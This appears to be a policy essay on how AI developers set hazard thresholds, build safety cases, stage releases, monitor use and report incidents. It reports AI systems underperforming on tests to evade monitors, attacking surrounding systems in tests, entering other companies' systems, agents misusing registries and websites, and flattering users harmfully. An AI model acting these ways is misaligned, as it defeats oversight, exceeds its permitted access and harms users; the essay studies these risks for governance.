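| Version in force | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Hazards with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up its own improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
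| How a hazard gets on the list | Anthropic publishes its criteria in regular Risk Reports | The hazard must meet five criteria | Google DeepMind selects threats that need the strictest safeguards |

A "misaligned" AI is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The three companies build similar models, but their lists differ. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI considered that hazard serious enough to delay a release. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. A developer can therefore test thoroughly and still miss a hazard that a competitor considers essential to test for.

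OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses which hazards get their own thresholds. A hazard must have a plausible path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant abilities. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it in the same way without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI puts other worrying abilities, such as working independently for long periods, in a separate group for further research. Requiring measurability makes sense in a policy that relies on tests, but it means that a hazard nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold, however dangerous it might be.

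Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and misaligned AI are very different from a simple test score. A model would meet the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because of automation. If models normally improved ninefold a year on Anthropic's measure, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic could predict such a doubling, but might recognise it only after it had begun.

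Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI explicitly depends on how a model is used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act independently and deceptively. The same model could be above the threshold when it runs much of an AI company's research but below it when it drafts letters for a small shop. Anthropic therefore can't fully assess this hazard by examining the model alone.

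Internal use is easier to address in one respect, because the developer chooses the tasks, tools and supervision. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, including any that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical threshold "irrespective of deployment plans". Google DeepMind has extended its approach to internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, reasoning that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk".

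These commitments leave gaps at lower levels of ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California and EU law, applies to internal use in only "some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight.

None of the three companies' policies has a detailed procedure for a hazard that nobody foresaw. Google DeepMind promises to develop its framework "as we identify new and emerging risks". In version 3.1, it also introduced "tracked capability levels" below its main thresholds. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these lead to an earlier assessment and proportionate safeguards. The levels should help Google DeepMind notice growing abilities in areas it already watches, but they are less likely to reveal a new kind of harm.

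Anthropic has to take into account "any other considerations material to our risk analysis" in its Risk Reports. This can cover unforeseen risks, but it doesn't require anyone to search for them. OpenAI can add a hazard to its list when it learns of one. Both provisions depend on someone noticing the problem first.

### Astra's cyber threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a threshold works in practice. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

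In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It strengthened its internal security and ran more tests without waiting for proof that Astra had these capabilities, which gave it some margin of safety.

One test contained 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspected that some of the attacks were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra performed far better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

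Experts then gave Astra harder targets. It built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

This conclusion still required judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and no score establishes how many that is. But OpenAI didn't need to know who Astra's customers would be, because an attack that works in a test could also work for someone with suitable tools and access.

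OpenAI then had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something without permission. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident described earlier, and it held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. For internal use, it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored the model's work and required alignment tests before staff could use it. Before release, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added filters to detect misuse.

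Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests in OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be much lower, because OpenAI has other filters and can act against suspicious accounts, or higher for a skilled attacker who learned from each refusal.

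OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on 3 September. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later. Under its framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI therefore set the threshold, judged the evidence and made the decision, although outside testers contributed.

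OpenAI had shown that Astra could do the dangerous work, so for this hazard it could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability. OpenAI's case for release relied on safeguards and restricted access, so assumptions about use mattered again, as in the earlier example of 200 criminal groups.

A model may also score below the threshold for a hazard because it is hiding what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do this. Still, a low score is evidence that a model can't do something only to the extent that testers can tell inability from concealment.

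### Safety cases and what counts as the context

Anthropic used to rely mainly on fixed tests tied to fixed safeguards. It now recommends that developers present "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety" at each threshold. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment.

Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. An engineer might argue that an aircraft can land safely on a wet runway of a certain length, and support this with braking tests and maintenance records. The same argument would not justify landing on ice. Stating the operating conditions in the safety case makes it clear where the evidence stops applying.

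The developer of a general-purpose model can't name every task its customers will have, but it can name the conditions under which it offers the model. For example, it might argue that a model is safe against misuse for biological weapons if all of the following are true:

- people can reach the model only through the developer's servers;
- filters check every conversation;
- staff investigate suspicious accounts within a day;
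- nobody outside the company can retrain the model.

The developer can make this argument without knowing whether customers are drafting emails or running a clinic. But it would need a new argument before publishing the model for anyone to download, because none of the conditions on the list would then hold.

These conditions are much less useful for everyday harms. In the triage example, servers and filters cannot determine whether a nurse checks the answers. The developer could specify "with a nurse reviewing every answer" as part of the context, but its safety case would then cover only one product, not the model in general.

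Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misaligned AI in a similar form, with eight main claims and the evidence for each. For instance, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be small. The report treats internal and external use separately. Anthropic also claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This claim is the most vulnerable to unknown uses and the hardest to support with a test.

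Breaking an argument into claims helps reviewers find the weak ones, but it can also show how uncertain the whole argument is. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims to be true and each is 95 per cent likely, the chance that all eight are true is about 66 per cent. Anthropic's argument is less fragile than that, because some of its claims concern safeguards that would still help if other claims were false.

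OpenAI came to safety cases more recently. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the new abilities that appear in each model make safety harder to argue for than it is with aircraft. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases as part of the company's own process, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release to customers.

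A safety case works best at the research stage, when OpenAI can describe the isolated computers a model runs on, the tasks it gets and the people who can stop it. The range of tasks grows once staff use the model for their own work, and after release customers control most of the context. A reviewer can therefore learn little about the risks after release from a convincing case for the research stage. OpenAI would need new evidence at each stage, which is a good reason to hold a review before moving to the next.

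### NIST's draft on misuse and California's SB 53

NIST has also drafted guidance that starts from harms. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) is for developers of powerful models that people could use for both good and seriously harmful purposes. Under the draft, a developer describes who might misuse a planned model and how, and estimates its capabilities from similar models. The developer decides in advance how much misuse risk to accept, measures the risk, manages it before release and watches for misuse afterwards.

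This suits an upstream developer better than Map 1.1 of NIST's main framework, because it is easier to list the aims of a few dangerous groups than the purposes of every customer. It doesn't cover accidents, such as a wrong triage answer given in good faith. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Compliance would be voluntary.

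California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to the website TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Harms that fall below the line

The most serious objection to these policies is that they leave out many harms. Unfair rankings of job applicants could affect millions of people without causing a catastrophe. The earlier flaw that injured ten patients across 1,000 clinics would also fall far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Even very large financial losses may not count. If bad financial advice cost 100 million users $500 each over ten years, the loss would be $50 billion, less than OpenAI's threshold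 of hundreds of billions. The loss would also be too gradual to count as "instantaneous", and people could probably repair some of it.

Developers reply that they use other policies for these harms. Anthropic explains in its scaling policy that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and that its Usage Policy and research on social effects address others. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combined the company's rules against fake accounts and deceptive campaigns, and clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, among other subjects, and reported better results than for Sol.

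Separate policies are reasonable because a company that had to treat every harm like a biological weapon would probably do the urgent work less well. Testing for emotional reliance also requires different experts and evidence from testing for cyberattacks.

A usage policy mainly sets rules for customers, while a capability threshold commits the developer to act before release. A patient who trusts a wrong answer about chest pain hasn't broken any rule, so enforcing the usage policy wouldn't help. OpenAI tested Astra's answers to health questions, but its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for health advice, so the framework would not have required OpenAI to delay the release over a poor score.

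## Staged release and monitoring of actual use

Tests before release can't show a developer how a patient alone at home will react to a wrong answer about chest pain. Some uses don't exist until the model is released. People try things the developer never considered, copy what works for others, and check the answers less often once they trust them. Supporters of staged release conclude that a developer can discover some uses and harms only by releasing the model.

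On this view, the developer should release the model gradually, watch how people use it, and be able to withdraw it. Society should also prepare to cope with unexpected harm, since some will occur before anyone notices. Holding the model back longer is a poor alternative, because patients would go without a good symptom checker and the developer would still know little about how they would use it.

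Suppose a flaw causes harm in 1 session in 10,000, and the developer needs a month to notice and fix it. If people run 10 million sessions that month, the flaw will cause harm in about 1,000 of them. If the developer limits use to 100,000 sessions, it will cause harm in about 10.

The cap also has to produce evidence. If people report only one case of harm in ten, the developer should expect one report on average from the capped month, and has about a 37 per cent chance of receiving none. If it receives none, it might widen access, believing the model was safe.

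### Widening access in steps

Measure 5.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer can start with vetted users and let in more as monitoring produces evidence. It can also delay publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model on one's own computer. OpenAI first restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of vetted testers.

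OpenAI had tried a different kind of staging in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four versions between February and November, from smallest to largest, and looked for misuse between releases. When it published the largest, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This finding was useful but limited, because a stronger model can attract people who had no use for a weaker one.

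Early users are rarely typical. A clinic that volunteers to try a symptom checker probably has staff who are interested in it and check its answers. Clinics that join a year later may be short of nurses. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 at the early clinics and 1 in 100 at the later ones, a developer who relies on the early results would underestimate the later rate by a factor of ten. A developer can reduce this problem by including some understaffed clinics from the start, with extra supervision.

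The last part of the method is reversal, which under Measure 4.2 can mean withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but if hundreds of clinics have rebuilt their telephone services around the symptom checker, doing so could leave patients with no triage. A release therefore becomes harder to reverse as more people depend on it, and the fallback plans that NIST recommends become more important.

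### Analysing conversations without staff reading them

To learn from a release, a developer has to know what people are doing with the model. Reading their conversations would intrude on their privacy, and no staff could read millions of them anyway. Anthropic built a system called Clio to deal with both problems. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Anthropic takes a random sample of conversations with its model Claude. Claude writes a short description of each one, leaving out private details.
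2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. Claude writes a title and a summary for each group.
4. The system drops groups that come from too few people, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private details.
5. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts browse them without opening any conversation.

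Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

That is accurate enough to show the main uses of a model, but rare uses are harder to measure. In the earlier triage example, people ran 1,000 triage sessions and 999,000 drafting sessions. If a system like Clio recognised 94 per cent of the triage sessions and mislabelled 1 in 1,000 drafting sessions as triage, it would find 940 real triage sessions and 999 false ones. More than half of the sessions it labelled as triage would be drafting. Analysts could still see that triage was happening, but they would count almost twice as many triage sessions as there were.

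Dropping small groups protects the privacy of people whose conversations are unusual, but it also hides uses that only a few people have discovered. The developer can lower the minimum group size or run a separate search for particular dangers, but either choice gives up some privacy.

Developers can also learn little from conversations about what happens afterwards. Clio could show that people ask about fevers, but not whether they then call a doctor. To find that out, the developer needs reports from users, clinics and researchers. It can also offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws. A bounty works well for a flaw that someone can repeat on demand, such as a prompt that gets past a filter, but less well for a harm that depends on circumstances such as a tired nurse at a busy clinic.

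### Measure 3.5 and updates to the Model Report

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release. It lists eleven methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use any particular method. Signatories that run their own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

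Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Outside evaluators may think of uses that the developer's staff did not.

Monitoring leads to action mainly through Measure 7.6. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives these examples:

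- a condition that the signatory named in advance has come true;
- the model's abilities, behaviour or tools have changed materially;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one;
- new evidence casts doubt on the earlier tests or assessment.

The Code addresses uses that nobody knew about at release most directly in its example about changed use. If banks began letting the flaw-finding model from the earlier example run unsupervised overnight, the developer might have to repeat its assessment.

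However, the developer decides whether a change is "material" and only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". The Code is stricter about the developer's own changes, which the developer cannot release until it has completed the new assessment. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. By comparison, use in the triage example grew tenfold in one month.

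### Reporting serious incidents

Other developers and the public can learn from an incident only if somebody reports it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires incident reports to reach the AI Office "without undue delay" and to include possible corrective measures. The European Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm.

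| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not from when the harm occurred. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. To make companies less reluctant to report, the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

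OpenAI reported the July 2026 Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), conclude that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones. One reason for doubt is that the Act defines a serious incident by its results. If a model broke out of a test and staff stopped it before it entered another company's computers, they would learn almost as much about the danger as they would from an actual breach. But the developer could argue that it had nothing to report because no serious harm had occurred.

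The Code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to consider near misses when they list their risks. A near miss can also be grounds for updating a signatory's Model Report or its whole safety framework. The AI Office might therefore hear about the failed breakout eventually, but the five-day deadline would not apply.

Two other OpenAI episodes show how unclear the threshold is. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a chat forum. The consultant Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that this didn't obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, and says OpenAI reported it anyway. Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported it. The other episode involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed in September that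 OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that these may not have covered even the Hugging Face breach. Three of the laws' four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially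 higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer often can't tell whether an incident meets all of those conditions until someone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena therefore want companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose failures of safety and security, even if nobody has been harmed. A lower threshold would produce more reports of little importance, and the AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But companies could send minor cases in periodic batches, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for less urgent events. This seems better than waiting for serious harm.

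In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. A White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report.

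### Utah's 500 patients

Staged release is much simpler for a product with one use. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician has to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that only a weekly sample.

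These numbers are easy to interpret because every patient adds evidence about the same task. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without one, the limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent. That limit may be acceptable for acne, especially as the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

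If a general-purpose model had 1,000 uses and its developer wanted to review 500 sessions of each, it would need 500,000 reviews. At five minutes each, they would take more than 40,000 hours, or over 20 years of work for one person. If a use made up only 1 session in 100,000, the developer would have to wait for about 50 million sessions to get 500 to review.

Even then, 500 sessions would be too few to detect rare but severe errors. The earlier flaw, which injured 1 triage patient in 100,000, would probably not show up. It would take about 300,000 triage sessions without an injury to be 95 per cent confident that the injury rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000. The developer would also have to decide whether triage for children was a separate use, and whether to start counting again with each new version of the model.

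A developer can estimate how common unlisted uses are, even though it cannot review them. In a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good originally developed for codebreaking, analysts divide the number of uses they have seen exactly once by the number of sessions they have examined. This gives roughly the chance that the next session will involve a use they haven't seen. If analysts examined 100,000 sessions and found 200 uses that appeared only once, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent. At 10 million sessions a day, about 20,000 would involve uses that nobody had reviewed.

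A developer could widen access when this figure fell below a level set beforehand. However, the method measures how new the uses are, not how dangerous, and it assumes that later users will resemble earlier ones. A system like Clio would also have to count rare uses before its privacy filter removed them. The closest equivalent to Utah's 500 patients is probably this estimate combined with a separate review target for each severe use the developer already knows about, such as triage.

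### Where monitoring fails

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see most conversations, add a filter to every copy or withdraw the model. Before publishing the weights, it can offer the model on its own servers for six months and study how people use it. But other people may retrain the published model or remove its safeguards, and the evidence from those six months may not apply to the altered copies. Searching public forums and software repositories after publication will reveal only the uses that people discuss openly.

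Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital, for example, run the model without sending patients' data to another company, and lets researchers examine it without asking permission. But publication can't be reversed, so a developer needs stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a service it can close. For catastrophic harms, the developer must again rely on tests of what the model can do, because it won't control who uses the model or how.

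Some customers are almost as hard to observe. A hospital may insist, for good reasons, that the developer keep none of its patients' conversations. The Code requires signatories to document how other firms build the model into their systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". The hospital could analyse the conversations itself and share only totals, such as the number of triage sessions each month and how many had no nurse review. Customers can also report problems. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, as well as tools for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels help once somebody has noticed a problem.

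Often nobody notices slow harms. Suppose that an assistant's rankings reduce older applicants' chance of an interview from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. Each ranking could look reasonable, and an employer with 40 applicants would see nothing unusual. A researcher using a standard statistical test would need records for about 6,000 older and 6,000 younger applicants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The developer has the conversations but not the interview results, and each employer has only its own results. Measure 3.5 suggests supporting outside research and talking to affected groups, and both are more likely to reveal this harm than reading chats.

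Harm can also happen before monitoring has any effect. About four months passed between the reported RubyGems activity and its public disclosure by outside researchers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test. Developers' own tests should be easier to monitor than use by millions of customers.

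Supporters of staged release can accept all this and limit their claim to harms that are small at first, visible and repairable, such as poor advice about acne. A biological attack doesn't fit that description, so a developer should still apply capability thresholds before the first stage.

### Preparing society for surprises

Some harms will get past every developer's monitoring, so other people need ways to limit the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences against AI risks and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, society can't rely only on making models behave well or keeping them away from dangerous people.

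Resilience here means being able to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better protected against criminals who use AI, an employee's accident with an AI tool, and an ordinary power cut. In the formula for expected harm, this preparation lowers the severity in many contexts, including some that nobody has listed.

There are good objections to relying on resilience. It shifts the burden from the developer that earns money from a model to the hospital that has to practise working without computers. It also offers little to someone who has already lost a job or a relative. And nobody has established how much resilience is enough, so a developer could use the idea to excuse a careless release. Kapoor and colleagues propose research on these questions, including measuring specific harms and finding ways to improve resilience,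 but they don't yet have results that show which preparations work.

Another difficulty is that harmful uses may begin before potential victims have prepared. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed at which society transforms will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI. That may give a hospital time to prepare before it adopts AI. But criminals can use a new model against the hospital as soon as they get access, even if the hospital has never used AI.

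Staged release can help with this if defenders get access first. The company that makes the hospital's appointment-booking program could use the flaw-finding model to repair its software before the public could use the same model to attack it. The model's developer would have to decide how long to wait before the public release, and getting every hospital to install the repairs might take longer than finding the flaws.

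## Could later uses have been foreseen? Three cases

Supporters of assessment before release respond to the case for staged release by arguing that developers could have predicted most of the uses that later caused trouble. Studies of how people use chat assistants give some evidence on this, as do three cases of harm that became public in 2025 and early 2026.

### What people do with chat assistants

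Anthropic (2026) analysed 1 million conversations from one week in February 2026, using privacy-preserving software like the system described earlier. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, summarises a similar report on ChatGPT by OpenAI and the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

Outside researchers can't see those conversations, so some ask users to donate their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses histories from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

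| Source | Sample | Main uses | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report, as summarised in *Brainrot* | ChatGPT, with 700 million users by mid-2025 | About 70% unrelated to work | Work and other uses both growing |
| Anthropic | Claude's chat service, February 2026 | Personal 42%, coursework 12%, the rest work | Personal up from 35% and coursework down from 19% in three months |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 ChatGPT conversations, December 2022 to February 2026 | Personal 55–64%, depending on the country; work and coursework about a fifth each | Conversations in which people express themselves up from a few per cent to about a fifth |
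| Karnam and colleagues | About 138,000 ChatGPT conversations, December 2022 to January 2026 | Health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%) the most common topics | Health up by 33% and mental health by 19% between an early model and GPT-4o |

None of these samples represents the general public. Both academic teams recruited people through websites that pay for small tasks, and Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations. Some of the changes may also be temporary, since Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays.

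Even so, a developer could have listed most of these purposes in 2022. Anthropic found that almost all the work tasks in its February sample had appeared in an earlier sample. This only partly supports the view that uses are foreseeable, because Anthropic matches conversations to O\*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and a use that isn't in the catalogue can't appear as a new task.

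Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted their conversations into OpenAI's 24 standard topics, then used software to group similar conversations without a preset list. The second method revealed clusters that the fixed list had hidden, of religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and of advice on earning money online in India and Pakistan. OpenAI's topic "Practical Guidance" doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice, although a wrong answer would do very different harm in each case.

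People also change how they use an assistant as they get used to it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months later. The proportion of conversations in which people shared feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81 per cent of the users. The comparison follows the same people, so the increase can't be due to newcomers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. The task count is cumulative, so it could only go up, but the rise in messages is a real change. A developer who watched new users for a month would miss much of what they did later.

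Developers cause some of these changes themselves. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media grew to 7.8 per cent of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent. A developer has less excuse for failing to foresee a change in use when it added the feature, or trained the model to propose the next step, that led to the change.

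Emotional use is the hardest to measure. Anthropic studied it in 2025 in a sample of, by its own count, 4,459,238 conversations. According to ForkLog, 2.9 per cent involved emotional support or personal advice, and less than 0.5 per cent involved companionship or roleplay. But *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

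Both figures can be right, because one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of people. Suppose that 100 people each have 300 conversations a year, and that 33 of them use ten of those conversations for emotional support. About a third of the people have used the assistant for support, but these conversations make up only 1.1 per cent of the total. A developer that looked only at the share of conversations could easily decide that emotional use was too rare to matter.

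The figures also vary by day of the week. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when more people asked for emotional support and medical advice. People don't always set out to use an assistant for emotional support. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that long coaching conversations occasionally turn into companionship.

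Developers could therefore foresee the broad kinds of use much better than how common each would become or how one would lead to another. Almost any harm looks predictable afterwards, so the dates of the warnings matter in the cases below. A fair standard is to count a harm as foreseeable if the developer or outside researchers had described it before release in enough detail to design a test for it.

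### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that people might treat a conversational system as human and rely on it in unsafe ways. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had confided for weeks in a chatbot on another company's app.

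OpenAI then saw early signs in its own tests of GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. In a passage on emotional reliance in the model's system card, published that August, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It said that these instances appeared benign and that the effects over longer periods needed more study. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026.

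In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users and validate their doubts and negative emotions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago".

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but no one intervened. In its November court reply, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. It also attributed the harm partly to his "unforeseeable use" of the product. Seven more lawsuits were filed against OpenAI in California on 6 November,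 four of them over suicides.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so each figure comes to about 1.2 million people.

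These figures show that the use was common enough to find early. If the rate had been similar in a trial with 10,000 ordinary adults, OpenAI should have expected about 15 people a week to show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some who did use ChatGPT may have found it helpful.

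This use is therefore hard to call unforeseeable. OpenAI had described emotional reliance eight months before Adam Raine died, and a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot had made international news two years before his death. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it did not foresee how common the use would become, since the donated histories also show that personal and emotional use grew greatly after 2023. But a developer that sees a risk in its own tests and says it needs study has a reason to measure it regularly. OpenAI did not announce until October 2025, 14 months after the system card, that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

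If the Raines' account of the 377 messages is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring also detected the danger, but the company had no rule about what to do next. Better forecasting before release would not have supplied that rule.

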